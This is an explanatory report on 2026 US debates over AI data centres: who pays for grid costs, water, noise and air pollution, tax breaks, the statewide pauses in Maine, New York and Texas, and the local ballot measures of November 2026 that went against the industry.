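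Federal regulators have not settled the matter either. In July, ratepayer advocates from five states complained that a federal order to PJM about large customers did not address who pays for upgrades to the wider network (Howland, 2026, *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs*). Writing for the Union of Concerned Scientists, Jacobs (2026) argues in *Talk on Data Center Reform is Cheap. Our Electricity Bills Are Not* that no single politician or regulator can keep all of these costs out of people's bills, but that utilities and data-centre companies could.

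In January 2026 Microsoft announced a five-part plan called "Community-First AI Infrastructure". The company promised to pay electricity rates high enough to cover the cost of supplying its data centres, to replenish more water than it uses, and not to ask towns for property tax cuts. The plan also covered local jobs and AI training.

On 4 March, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), which President Trump promoted. They promised to "build, bring, or buy" the power they need, pay for the grid upgrades that serve their data centres, and negotiate separate rates that they will pay whether or not they use the electricity. In July more than 200 others signed, including utilities, data-centre developers and 23 governors, all Republicans. The governors promised to carry out the principles "to the greatest extent possible".

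The pledge is not binding by itself. Companies can leave it whenever they like, as Inside Climate News noted, and they face no apparent penalty for breaking it, according to Engadget's *More than 200 companies sign Trump's 'pledge' to protect consumers*. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission cannot enforce it. States could write its terms into their tariffs, but the pledge doesn't require them to, as the analyst Nick Zenkin pointed out in Latitude Media's *Energy industry greets White House data center deal with a shrug*. Zenkin called it "basically a big press event" unless someone turns it into contracts or tariffs.

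The White House's *President Trump’s Ratepayer Protection Pledge Secures American AI Dominance, Protects Consumers* (2026) lists agreements between utilities and technology companies, including one in Indiana that the administration expects to return at least $1.4 billion to NiSource's customers over 15 years. These savings are mostly projections, and the administration has an interest in making them look large. Still, a utility can enforce a signed contract, so it is reasonable for a town to ignore the pledge and ask to see the contract.

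Congress has considered making the principle law. On 16 September 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Ratepayer Protection Act by 417 votes to 3. The bill covers customers of 100 MW or more, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *Ratepayer Protection Act Should Apply to All Large Electricity Users* (2026). Analysts at ClearView Energy Partners thought it would mostly reinforce what states were already doing and was unlikely to pass the Senate before the November elections (Howland, *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*, 2026).

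Klaus and MacCarthy see an emerging consensus that data centres should cover their own costs. (They disclose that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft donate to Brookings.) A year earlier, they write, the industry's supporters were still saying that more data centres would lower electricity rates. This change is probably the opposition's clearest policy success, though most states have not yet adopted the full set of protections.

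### Water

Many data centres are cooled by evaporating water, which removes it from the local supply. Data centres can also use water indirectly, because fuel-burning and nuclear power plants use it to generate their electricity. A December 2024 report by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that US data centres consumed about 17 billion gallons on site in 2023, and that generating their electricity consumed about 211 billion gallons, or about 12 times as much.

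American data centres use little water on site compared with the national supply, so it is wrong to say that AI is draining the nation's water. Public water systems withdraw around 39 billion gallons a day, and data centres use less than half that amount for cooling in a whole year.

Data centres can, however, use a large share of a single town's water. In The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, Google's data centres used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021. The public learned this only after the city had gone to court to keep the figure secret from a newspaper. But a 2024 study by the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), the research arm of Virginia's legislature, found that most data centres in the state used no more water than a large office building, while a few used far more.

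How large a data centre's water use seems depends on what it is compared with, as the protest in California's Imperial County shows. The 260 million gallons a year that worried Ivan DelSol would supply about 2,400 homes using 300 gallons a day each. But the county's irrigation district has rights to roughly 1 trillion gallons a year from the Colorado River, most of it for farms, and the data centre would take less than 0.03% of that. The river is badly overused, so it is reasonable to question any new demand, but farmers' choice of crops will affect the river far more than this project will.

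Companies usually reply, correctly, that they can cool data centres with little or no fresh water, but dry cooling systems tend to need more electricity, especially on hot days. A town that insists on dry cooling may therefore save its own water but increase water use at a power plant elsewhere, which can be worthwhile if water is scarcer in the town than near the plant. Microsoft's promise to replenish more water than it uses helps a community only if the company restores the water in the same basin. Residents need to know where a project's water comes from, how much it will use on the hottest day and over the year, and what else depends on that source.

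### Noise and air pollution

Data-centre noise comes from the fans and chillers that remove heat, and from generators during tests and power cuts. The fans can run day and night, so people may find a moderate hum harder to live with than a louder sound that stops. JLARC found that noise was a problem for some Virginians who lived close to data centres, though it was unlikely to damage their hearing. Noise is among the easiest complaints for local governments to deal with. They can set a limit at the property line, require distance from homes, and ask for a sound study before they approve the building.

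Air pollution is a more serious concern where a data centre generates its own power. Most sites have emergency diesel generators, but these run so rarely that JLARC considered their contribution to regional pollution small. Gas turbines that run every day, by contrast, regularly emit nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog and can worsen asthma.

In Memphis, xAI installed turbines before it had permits. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents the NAACP in the dispute, counted 35 in spring 2025. Local officials had treated them as temporary and exempt from permits, and in July 2025 the county's health department granted a permit for 15. The area already had heavy industry and poor air, which makes it hard to say how much the turbines have harmed anyone's health but is also a good reason not to add to the pollution.

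Efforts to protect ratepayers can make local air pollution worse. The White House's list of successes includes Crusoe's new 900 MW campus in Abilene, Texas, which gets all its electricity from on-site gas generators and batteries. This puts little strain on the grid, but people nearby have to live beside a large gas plant. The pledge also calls for companies to offer their backup generators to the grid when power is scarce, which would mean running more diesel engines near people's homes. Both ideas might appeal to people worried mainly about bills but not to people with asthma.

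### Tax breaks and jobs

More than 30 states exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax. Servers are expensive and owners replace them every few years, so the exemption can cost states far more than legislators expected. Good Jobs First, a research group critical of corporate subsidies, reported in 2025 that Texas had raised its estimate of the cost for that fiscal year from $130 million to $1 billion in less than two years. Klaus and MacCarthy note that a similar exemption in Pennsylvania is projected to cost $517 million a year by 2030–31.

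Texas charges a state sales tax of 6.25%, so $1 billion in lost tax implies $16 billion of purchases in one year. To qualify for the longest exemption, a large data centre has to invest at least $500 million but create only 40 jobs. A company that bought $3 billion of equipment would save about $188 million. If it created only the required 40 jobs, each would cost Texas $4.7 million.

Supporters reasonably object that the state loses money only on data centres that would have come anyway. JLARC estimated in 2019 that 90% of the investment that received Virginia's exemption would have gone elsewhere without it. Data centres also pay property tax to local governments and schools rather than to the state, though in Texas this can reduce what the state has to spend on schools. In Virginia localities with established data centres, JLARC found that they provided from less than 1% to 31% of local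 revenue. The top of that range is enough to keep homeowners' taxes noticeably lower.

The 90% estimate is less reassuring now that so many states offer the exemption. If every state offers it, companies may choose much the same sites as they would if none did, but pay less tax. But no state wants to be the first to stop. The Texas exemption probably costs the state treasury more than it brings in, although some counties and school districts still gain from it.

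The claim that data centres create few permanent jobs is largely correct. JLARC, Virginia's legislative audit commission, found that a typical 250,000-square-foot data centre in the state employed about 50 people full time, roughly half of them contractors. Building one took up to about 1,500 workers at the busiest point, but only for a year or so. The industry's larger figures mostly come from construction and from jobs at other businesses. JLARC estimated that data centres supported 74,000 jobs in Virginia each year, most of them connected with construction. Electricians can move from site to site while the boom lasts, but these jobs don't guarantee much lasting work in any one host town.

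Under the White House pledge, companies promise to hire locally and train workers, but it includes no job numbers. A county with little other industry may still gain from a data centre, mainly through property tax, unless it has waived that tax to attract the project.

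## Statewide pauses in Maine, New York and Texas

In 2026 Maine's legislature and the governors of New York and Texas each tried to temporarily halt large data centres, using different powers. A town can keep a data centre out, but it has no say over electricity prices and little influence on a neighbouring town that takes the project instead. States can do more about both problems because they regulate utilities and issue many of the environmental permits.

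| Measure | Date in 2026 | What it halts | Threshold | When the pause ends | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maine, LD 307 | Passed 14 April | State and local approvals | 20 MW | 1 November 2027 | Vetoed 24 April |
| New York, legislature's bill | Passed 4 June | State permits | 20 MW | After one year | Still unsigned on 2 December |
| New York, Executive Order 62 | Signed 14 July | Permits from the state's environmental agency | 50 MW | When an environmental review is complete | Took effect at once |
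| Texas, governor's directive | Issued 3 August | Progress towards a grid connection | None stated | When an audit is complete | Took effect at once |

### Maine's veto

Maine's legislature was the first in the country to pass a statewide pause on data centres, according to Bloomberg Government's *Maine Lawmakers Pass First-in-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Democratic Representative Melanie Sachs, who sponsored the bill, wanted to give officials time to write rules before the industry outgrew them, as it had in other states.

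The Maine Legislature's *Committee Amendment "A" to H.P. 207, L.D. 307* would have barred municipalities and state agencies from accepting applications for data centres of 20 MW or more, or issuing any approval for their development, construction or operation, until 1 November 2027. This would have stopped even a project that needed only one more permit. The amendment had no exemptions. The 20 MW threshold is low for a new AI data centre, but it equals the average electricity demand of about 3% of Maine's households.

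The bill would also have created a council to study who should pay for grid upgrades, how to protect water, and whether developers should be able to use non-disclosure agreements. The council would have reported by 1 February 2027, leaving legislators nine months to act before the pause ended. This partly answers Brookings' objection that a pause achieves little unless officials use the time.

Governor Janet Mills agreed with almost all of this. In her veto letter, she called a moratorium "appropriate" given what data centres had done to electricity rates and the environment in other states (Office of the Governor of Maine, 2026). She would have signed the bill if it had exempted one project, a $550 million data centre at a former paper mill in Jay.

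The mill made up about 22% of the town's tax base when it closed in 2023, according to the Office of the Governor of Maine's *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*. Jay has fewer than 5,000 people, so the promised 100 permanent jobs would have mattered far more there than in a suburb of Washington. Mills also argued that the developers would avoid harming ratepayers by reusing the mill's buildings, water supply and electrical equipment. That could save money on some new power lines, though the data centre would still compete with other New England customers for electricity.

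Overriding the veto required two-thirds of the votes cast in each chamber. On 29 April the House voted 72 to 65 to override, 20 short of the 92 votes needed, according to the Maine House of Representatives' *Roll Call No. 828V* (2026). The override would have failed even if all 13 members who missed the vote had supported it, because it would then have had 85 votes and needed 100. The bill had first passed with less than two-thirds of the vote in each chamber, 79 to 62 in the House and 21 to 13 in the Senate, according to The Maine Monitor's *Jay data center can proceed*.

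On the same day, Mills set up a 15-person advisory council by executive order. It has much the same job as the council proposed in the bill, and a deadline of 29 January 2027 (Office of the Governor of Maine's *Governor Mills Signs Executive Order to Establish Maine Data Center Advisory Council*). Mills had already signed LD 713, a separate law that excludes data centres from the state's tax incentives for business development.

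By 12 June, seven weeks after the veto, the Jay project was on hold. Sentinel Data Centers, which was going to run the site, had told the mill's owner, JGT2 Redevelopment, that it did not intend to go ahead "at this point", according to Connecticut Public's *Developer halts plans for data center at former Jay paper mill* (2026). JGT2 had told legislators in the spring that construction would begin in July.

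Mills gave up a statewide pause for a single project whose operator could still withdraw. She could not have known that Sentinel would leave, so it would be unfair to judge the veto entirely by that outcome. The fight over the moratorium may even have made the company more cautious. Legislators who receive a similar request could ask to see what the operator has committed to, and limit the exemption to a project that starts construction by a fixed date.

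### Maine's second attempt

The next governor, Hannah Pingree, is more sympathetic to a pause. At a forum the day after the veto, four of the five Democrats running for governor said Mills had been wrong, according to Seitz-Wald's *Democratic Governor Candidates Break with Mills on Data Centers*. Pingree called the veto "unfortunate" and passing the moratorium "incredibly urgent". The fifth, clean-energy executive Angus King III, objected to changing the rules for a developer who had followed them and obtained permits. His objection applies to any pause that covers projects already under way, and it is stronger when a company has spent money relying on a permit than when it has only applied for one.

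The Jay project has since revived. The mill's owner applied to state regulators for permits on 9 November, and a day later Pingree said Jay should not be a "testing ground" for data centres (Valigra, 2026, *Hannah Pingree says Jay shouldn’t be data center ‘testing ground’*).

That week Senator Nicole Grohoski announced that she had resubmitted LD 307's moratorium, with the same end date of 1 November 2027 (Butts, 2026, *Sen. Grohoski, Sen.-elect Warren announce plan for regulating data centers*). If the wording stays the same, the moratorium will stop regulators from issuing the permits that Jay's owner has just requested.

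Grohoski's bill is an emergency measure, so it would take effect immediately but needs the support of two-thirds of each chamber. Ordinary laws in Maine take effect 90 days after the legislature adjourns. If the 2027 session ended in mid-June, as it normally would, an ordinary law would take effect in mid-September and the pause would last about seven weeks. For a longer pause, supporters need the two-thirds majority they lacked in April, an early adjournment or a later end date.

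Maine may adopt data-centre rules before it adopts a pause. *What Maine's proposed data center rules would do* (Shepherd, 2026) reports that a state advisory council recommended rules in the first week of December that would remove several incentives developers often seek. Sophie Warren, a newly elected state senator, has submitted a bill to put the council's main recommendations into law. If it passes quickly, the case for a pause will be weaker, because the main purpose of LD 307 was to allow time to develop such rules.

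### New York's bill and Governor Hochul's order

New York's legislature passed the Responsible Data Center Development Act on 4 June 2026. The bill would impose a one-year pause on state permits for new data centres with a peak demand of 20 MW or more while the Department of Environmental Conservation reports on the industry's effects, according to Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026). It would also create separate electricity and water rates for large data centres and require a public hearing before the state grants a permit.

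On 14 July, Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order 62 instead of signing or vetoing the bill. The order tells the DEC to stop issuing discretionary permits for data centres that can use 50 MW or more. Discretionary permits are those that officials can refuse or attach conditions to. Foley & Lardner, a law firm, reported that an administration official called the bill complicated and said the order was the fastest way to act while talks with legislators continued.

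The DEC doesn't issue a general permit for data centres, but a very large one would be hard to build and run without other permits from the agency. It may need one for the air pollution from its generators, another to take large amounts of water, and another to build on or near a wetland. A 300 MW project like the ones in Lysander and Lansing could therefore win every local vote and still be unable to open because it lacked a DEC permit.

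Under the order, towns can still approve or refuse data centres, and projects that need no discretionary DEC permit can go ahead. New York's more than 130 existing data centres can keep running, but Kosek and Lee (2026) point out in *New York Imposes One-Year Moratorium On Data Center Construction* that the order covers expansions as well as new buildings. The order exempts data centres used mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or certain kinds of research.

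Projects already in progress continue under the old rules if the DEC had declared their applications complete before 14 July. The others have to wait, including those whose developers had applied but had not yet submitted all the paperwork. The rule is more generous than Maine's, which would have stopped complete applications too.

DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) describes the order as narrower than the bill. The difference in thresholds matters most for mid-sized projects. The bill would stop a 33 MW data centre like the one in Vernon, California, but the order would not. A developer planning a 60 MW data centre could avoid the order by cutting it to 49 MW, though the bill could still stop the project if it became law.

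But much of the planned capacity is in larger projects. In May 2026, data centres accounted for nearly 12 GW of the requests to connect to New York's grid, and more than 8 GW of that had arrived in 2025. That would supply about 10 million average homes, more than the state has. Developers will not build all of it, but even a quarter would be a large addition to a grid whose summer peak is around 32 GW.

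The order may be stricter than the bill in one respect, because it has no fixed end date. Hochul has said the pause will last about a year, and Kosek and Lee describe it as lasting up to a year, but Foley & Lardner found no deadline in the order. In *Data Center Moratorium Executive Order Response*, state Assembly member Anna Kelles welcomed the lack of a fixed end date because it means the state will finish studying data centres before it issues more permits.

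### The review that ends New York's pause

The pause lasts until the Department of Public Service, which oversees utilities, completes a "generic environmental impact statement" on large data centres. New York law requires state and local agencies to study environmental effects before making a decision that could do significant harm. They usually study one project at a time, but a generic statement covers a whole class of projects, so officials can consider combined effects. For example, five data centres might together take too much water from a lake, even if the amount each one takes would be acceptable on its own.

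The process has several steps under the state's ordinary rules:

1. The agency publishes a draft list of the questions it will study, known as the scope, and asks for comments.
2. It writes a draft statement describing the likely effects, the alternatives and ways to reduce the harm.
3. The public has at least 30 days to comment on the draft. In this case, there must also be a hearing.
4. The agency publishes a final statement that responds to the comments.
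5. After at least 10 more days, agencies can issue written findings that explain what they have decided and why.

The DEC can use a finished statement to set conditions, such as limits on generators or water, and then return to individual applications. The statement does not itself approve or forbid any particular data centre, but a developer whose project fits the conditions may have less left to study.

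New York has used a generic review as a pause before, and that review took much longer than a year. In 2008 Governor David Paterson told the DEC to update its generic statement on gas drilling to cover large-scale fracking. The state issued no permits for large-scale fracking during the review, and banned it after the DEC finished in 2015.

Data centres may be easier to study than fracking was, because New York already has many of them, whereas it had almost no experience of large-scale fracking in 2008. Politics and a separate health review also contributed a lot to the fracking delay. Still, a developer deciding whether to wait cannot rely on Hochul's estimate, and an opponent has an incentive to ask for a longer, more thorough review.

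The order also gave the state's economic development agency 60 days, until 12 September, to write guidance for towns negotiating with developers over benefits such as roads, child care or direct payments. The guidance is useful to small towns dealing with a large company's lawyers, but it assumes that some data centres will go ahead, which some opponents do not accept.

The legislature's bill had not yet reached Hochul's desk on 2 December, according to *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (Dalban, 2026). A six-month delay is normal in New York, where the legislature passes hundreds of bills in June and sends them to the governor in batches until the end of the year. Governors often agree to sign a bill if legislators promise to amend it in January. A compromise could therefore keep the new rates for data centres while raising the 20 MW threshold closer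 to 50 MW.

### Texas freezes grid connections

Texas had been one of the states keenest to attract data centres, and it first tried to control them without stopping any. In June 2025 Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, signed Senate Bill 6, which covers electricity users of 75 MW or more. According to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), the law requires them to disclose more about their plans and to accept cuts to their power in some circumstances.

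A year later, Abbott asked for much more in a letter to the state's utility regulator and main grid operator, dated 10 June 2026 by the governor's office. He called for new data centres to pay for their own grid connections and add generation to the grid. FOX 4's *Texas Gov. Abbott calls for regulations on data centers, contrasting previous stance* reported that they would also have to recycle their cooling water and report their electricity and water use every year. The Texas Tribune's *Abbott recommends sweeping data center regulation, including eliminating sales tax exemption* (2026) reported that the proposals included ending the state's costly sales tax exemption. Most of the proposals were for the legislature, which does not meet until January 2027.

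On 3 August, Governor Abbott ordered regulators to audit every data centre seeking a connection to the main Texas grid before any of them could move forward (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit*, 2026). Projects that failed to meet the state's requirements would be refused a connection. Webb (2026), in *Texas governor puts data center grid approvals on hold*, called the order a "striking reversal" by a governor who faced re-election in November.

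The auditors have to ask each project about five things:

- the tax breaks and other public money it receives or expects
- how much power it will take from the grid and how much it will generate
- where its water will come from and how it will cool its equipment
- what it will do about noise, light, traffic and distance from neighbours
- who owns and controls it

The questions closely match residents' complaints at town meetings. But the directive calls for information from projects and sets no limit on noise or water use.

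The audit also has a more technical purpose. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid, was considering requests for over 474 GW, about 90% of it for data centres. That is more than five times ERCOT's record demand and slightly more than the average demand of the United States in 2025, about 460 GW.

Developers won't build all of this. Some ask for connections at several sites and intend to use only one, while others have land and a plan but no customer. ERCOT still has to decide which lines and power plants to prepare for, and a wrong guess could leave ratepayers paying for equipment nobody uses. Removing speculative requests would also help serious developers, who would have fewer rivals ahead of them.

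The audit delayed everyone in the short term. ERCOT postponed "Batch Zero", its first study to assess large projects together, according to Kelemen's *Texas halts data center approvals, orders audit*. Such studies show whether the lines can carry the extra power and what upgrades they need, so a project cannot progress far without one.

Jones Day's *Texas Pauses Data Center Approvals for Statewide Audit, Stops Short of Ban* (2026) describes the directive as a pause rather than a ban. Linklaters' *Texas hits pause on new data center grid connections* notes that it does not affect data centres already in operation. The governor's announcement covers only the grid-connection process and does not mention environmental permits. A project that generated all its own power, like Crusoe's gas-powered campus in Abilene, would not need ERCOT's approval. An audit meant to protect the grid could therefore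 encourage some developers to burn more gas on site.

A freeze on the state's environmental permits would close much of that gap, because large gas turbines need air permits. Later reports described a halt to new permits in September, followed by a first permit for a SpaceX project. That halt would go beyond what Abbott announced on 3 August.

Oregon also paused permits, in October 2026. It had already passed the kind of law that supporters of data centres often recommend as an alternative to a pause. The law, passed in 2025 and known as the POWER Act, requires regulators to put users of more than 20 MW in a separate class so that they pay the costs they cause.

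### Do state pauses send projects elsewhere?

The most common economic objection to a state pause is that developers will build the same data centres in another state. Bloomberg Government reported that the Maine State Chamber of Commerce made a version of this argument against LD 307, saying that a pause would hurt the state's ability to compete. If developers do build elsewhere, a state that pauses construction gives up tax revenue and building work without reducing the total electricity or water that data centres use.

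Many projects can probably move, because a company training an AI model doesn't need to be near its users and can choose a site largely for cheap power, land and tax breaks. If Virginia's tax exemption attracted as much investment as the legislature's research arm estimated, a ban on permits can presumably drive some away.

But a developer can wait out a pause, unlike a permanent tax. Moving means finding new land, winning over another town and joining another queue for a grid connection. If that takes two years, a company has little reason to leave a state that will reopen in one. It has more reason to leave if it doesn't know when the state will reopen. By this reasoning, the New York and Texas pauses, which have no fixed end dates, are more likely to drive projects away than a pause like Maine's, with an end date in the law.

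The effect of a pause also depends on how much of the industry the state would have hosted. Maine would have hosted little of it, so a pause there would have had almost no effect on the national total. Texas is a more serious loss to developers because it was one of the main places they would have gone to escape restrictions elsewhere. As more states adopt pauses, each remaining state gets more applications and probably more opposition.

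Whether opponents have failed when a project moves to another state depends on what they wanted. A Lysander resident worried about noise is spared it if the data centre is built in Ohio instead. Ratepayers in New York might also benefit, though a project that moved to Pennsylvania would raise the capacity prices that households pay across the PJM region. For opponents concerned about climate change, the move could be worse than building in New York, since upstate New York gets most of its electricity from hydroelectric and nuclear plants and many alternative sites rely more on gas. This advantage would be partly offset, because New York would probably burn more gas to serve a large new customer. Opponents who fear advanced AI gain nothing if the project is built elsewhere.

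Not every cancelled project reappears elsewhere. Sentinel left Jay although no moratorium was in force, and the enormous total of requests in Texas suggests that many announced data centres would never have opened anywhere. States and campaigners will therefore overstate the effect of a pause if they count all of these projects as lost investment or as victories.

### A national pause

A federal moratorium would stop projects from moving between states. In December 2025 more than 230 environmental groups called for one, and Senator Bernie Sanders said a halt would give democracy a chance to catch up with the technology. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez later introduced a bill with the same 20 MW threshold as Maine's, but its moratorium would last until Congress passed a comprehensive AI law.

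On costs, supporters can make a better case for a national pause than for most state pauses, because no state alone can settle capacity prices or stop states from competing through tax exemptions. A national pause would give states time to agree on common terms, and no state would lose a project to another by asking for more.

The bill would give AI companies, which need new data centres, a reason to want Congress to pass a law, but also a reason to push for a weak one, because any law that counted as comprehensive would end the pause. If Congress failed to agree, as it usually has on AI, the moratorium would in practice become an indefinite ban.

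Opponents of the bill warn most often about China. American companies might also build in Canada or the Persian Gulf, which would shift construction abroad and leave the US with less control over the computers. Congress could limit this by restricting exports of advanced chips, as the US already does for some countries, but it could not stop China from building its own data centres with its own chips. How much this matters depends on how much of the current American lead comes from greater computing power, and on how long the pause lasts.

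A national pause would also override places that want a data centre. Jay's town government, county commissioners and local chamber of commerce all asked for one. A pause could even give the largest AI companies, which already have many data centres, an advantage over smaller rivals that could not build any. These objections are weaker against a six-month pause than against an indefinite one.

The Trump administration wants data centres built faster. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up permits for large data centres and make federal land available for them. In a December 2025 order he criticised state laws on AI and asked for federal legislation to override many of them. But he said this legislation should generally leave state laws on data-centre infrastructure in place, apart from broad permitting reforms. Under that approach states could still impose pauses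 like New York's.

The administration has partly addressed opponents' concerns about electricity bills with its Ratepayer Protection Pledge. Congress is also willing to make data centres pay their costs, but not to stop them. The House passed its ratepayer bill almost unanimously, while the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez moratorium bill has made little progress. The moratorium would need Trump's agreement or two-thirds of both chambers to become law, and Maine's much milder bill failed to meet the equivalent requirement.

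## The data-centre votes of November 2026

On 3 November 2026, the day of the US midterm elections, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres and voted against the industry on 40 of them. Montminy's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), a guide published by a lobbying firm, cites these figures from Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections. No state held a statewide vote on data centres, so each result applies to a single city, village, township or county.

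CNBC also counted 41 measures in ten states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). But Ruddock's *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (2026) reports direct votes in thirteen states, which is the number of states that had at least one local measure at any time in 2026. California, Florida, Illinois, Kansas, Maine, Nevada, New Jersey, North Dakota, Ohio and Wisconsin voted on 3 November, while Arkansas, Michigan and New Hampshire had measures only on other dates.

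Redbud Consulting, a polling firm, tracked 45 measures on the day, according to Rogelberg's *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’* (2026). The firm's website, *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), lists local news reports and election offices as sources alongside Ballotpedia, which may explain the four extra measures. The only exception in both counts is the town of Harwood, North Dakota.

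By 13 November, Americans had decided 47 data-centre measures in 2026 and voted against data centres in 46 of them, according to *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026). Four more measures were due in December.

### What a yes vote meant

A yes vote restricted data centres in 28 of the 41 measures and permitted or supported them in the other 13. The effect of a yes vote often depends on whether the measure is an initiative or a referendum. Residents petition for an initiative to propose a new rule, which a yes vote adopts. If they want to undo something their council has already approved, they petition for a referendum, where a yes vote usually upholds the council's decision. In Clarksville, Arkansas, for example, opponents collected 425 signatures against an ordinance authorising up to $50 billion in bonds for a data centre, and then had to ask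 people to vote no in the election planned for 1 December.

| Place | Measure | A yes vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunbury, Ohio | Ban data centres above 25 MW | Restricts | Yes |
| Bloomington, Illinois | Advise the city to pause data centres | Restricts | Yes |
| Harwood, North Dakota | Require more review of large industrial projects | Restricts | No |
| Wilmington, Ohio | Rezone four parcels for data centres | Permits | No, on all four |
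| Four townships in Madison County, Illinois | Advise officials to permit data centres | Permits | No |

Voters approved 27 of the 28 restrictions and rejected all 13 measures that favoured data centres. People who are confused by a ballot question or wary of change tend to vote no, but if that tendency had decided these elections, most of the restrictions would have failed too.

The measures vary a lot in strength. Montminy sorts the 50 known for the whole year into 24 bans and moratoriums, ten advisory questions, nine votes on a specific project and seven rules about zoning or future approvals. Advisory votes do not bind officials. A measure in Wisconsin requires voter approval for any development costing more than $450 million.

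The 27 restrictions that passed on 3 November included five full bans, 12 partial bans and three six-month moratoriums, according to Ballotpedia's breakdown in Greenwood's *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (2026). *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) therefore overstates the results when it says that voters everywhere but Harwood banned data centres or halted all planned ones. It also reports that 77% of all voters in these elections opposed data-centre development.

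### Ohio's charter amendments

Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures, and voters sided against data centres in all of them, according to The Highland County Press' *Data centers go 0-for-21 in ballot initiatives around Ohio*. The measures covered 18 communities, because Wilmington held four votes. Its city leaders had asked voters to rezone four parcels of land for data centres, and roughly 80% voted no each time. Ohio was already one of the most restrictive states at local level. Rogelberg (2026), in *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums*, counted 125 moratoriums before any of the new measures took effect.

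Conserve Ohio, a bipartisan group that opposes hyperscale data centres, backed ten of Ohio's measures, all of them amendments to city or village charters. A charter works like a local constitution, and in Ohio only the voters can change it, whereas a council can repeal an ordinance at its next meeting. A developer who wants to build in one of these places now has to persuade voters instead of a few council members.

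All ten amendments passed. Jessica Baker, a co-founder of Conserve Ohio, told Ruddock that support reached about 70% or more in several places, including Sunbury, Pataskala, Urbana, Granville and Trenton. Whalen's *Voters across the country reject data centers* (2026) quotes Nick Owens, an attorney with the group, describing people "putting partisan differences aside". The group had helped many communities draft their ballot language, which is probably why the texts are similar.

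Sunbury's amendment adds Section 11.05, "Prohibition of Construction of a Data Center", to the city charter, according to the local news site 1808Delaware (2026). Despite its heading, the section bans only data centres using more than 25 MW, as do the measures in Conneaut, Defiance and Oregon (a city near Toledo), according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). About 21,000 average homes use that much electricity. The limit allows a company's own server rooms but bans nearly every new data centre built for AI.

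Trapnell says that Granville, Hubbard, Urbana, Upper Sandusky and Piqua went further and approved outright bans. This is probably wrong for at least one of them, because Ballotpedia found only five full bans nationwide, some of them in California and Florida. Before the election, The Reporting Project's *Petition to ban large scale data centers in Johnstown has enough signatures* described Granville's amendment as a ban on large data centres.

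Granville and Pataskala are both in Licking County, which has 49 data centres approved, under construction or in operation, according to The Reporting Project's *Heath rejects petitions to put a data center ban*. Petitions for similar bans in neighbouring Heath and Johnstown did not reach the November ballot. Heath's officials rejected the petition there, and Johnstown residents submitted theirs two days before the deadline, too late for the council to gather enough members for a special meeting.

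A few hundred signatures can be enough to force one of these votes. A petition in Heath needed 220, or 10% of the 2,199 people who had voted there the previous November. In Trenton, the city council refused to put a petition with 336 valid signatures on the ballot. That was 26% of the 1,277 people who had voted in the last municipal election but 4% of the city's 8,197 registered voters, and the dispute appears to have been about which group the 10% rule referred to. The Ohio Supreme Court ordered the city to hold the vote, according to Court News Ohio's *Trenton Must Place Data-Center-Ban Amendment on Special Election Ballot*.

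Changing the state constitution is much harder. Conserve Ohio wanted a statewide ban on data centres above 25 MW but did not collect the necessary 413,487 signatures by 1 July. The group now hopes to reach the 2027 ballot (Henry, *Ohio proposed constitutional amendment to ban data centers*). Its success in November may make that more difficult, because Ohio requires signatures equal to 10% of the votes cast in the latest election for governor, and record turnout in 2026 raised that number (Kasler, 2026, *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers*).

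A new state law might also override the ten local bans. Ohio's constitution lets cities govern themselves, but their zoning cannot conflict with the state's general laws. If the legislature passed a law protecting data centres, the courts would have to decide whether it overrode the charters.

### Harwood, North Dakota

Harwood, a town of fewer than 1,000 people about ten miles from Fargo, voted 325 to 105 (76% to 24%) against a measure that would have changed how it reviews all large industrial projects. Several headlines described it as a vote on data centres. Under the measure, developers would have needed an independent review of their technical claims and at least one public hearing, and the town would have had to justify any approval in writing with "substantial" evidence.

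The measure grew out of a dispute over Polaris Forge 2, a 280 MW data centre that Applied Digital is building in Harwood for Oracle. The mayor, Blake Hankey, signed a non-disclosure agreement with the company in July 2025. The public learned of the project in August, and the city council approved it in September. Michael Swartz, a software developer who has lived in Harwood for nearly 20 years, helped found Voices of Harwood, the group that drafted the amendment.

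Swartz blames the proposal's defeat partly on the campaign against it. The regional chamber of commerce joined a group of residents to pay for leaflets, and Hankey argued that the reviews "would have been financially burdensome to a city our size". Swartz also told the Minot Daily News that someone had rewritten the ballot summary to make the proposal sound more onerous (*Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote*, 2026). He said he would probably have voted no if he had read only the summary.

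These complaints may be fair, but opponents of restrictions used similar arguments elsewhere and lost. In Grove City, Ohio, they warned that a charter amendment could harm other kinds of development (Geniusz, 2026, *Grove City's Issue 28 seeks to prevent development*), but voters passed it. The developer Headwaters was still hoping to build at least six warehouses of servers there, so a yes vote could stop them. In Harwood, the data centre was already under construction, and the amendment would not have affected it. Residents there who disliked the project had less to gain from a yes vote, and those worried about the cost of reviews had a reason to vote no.

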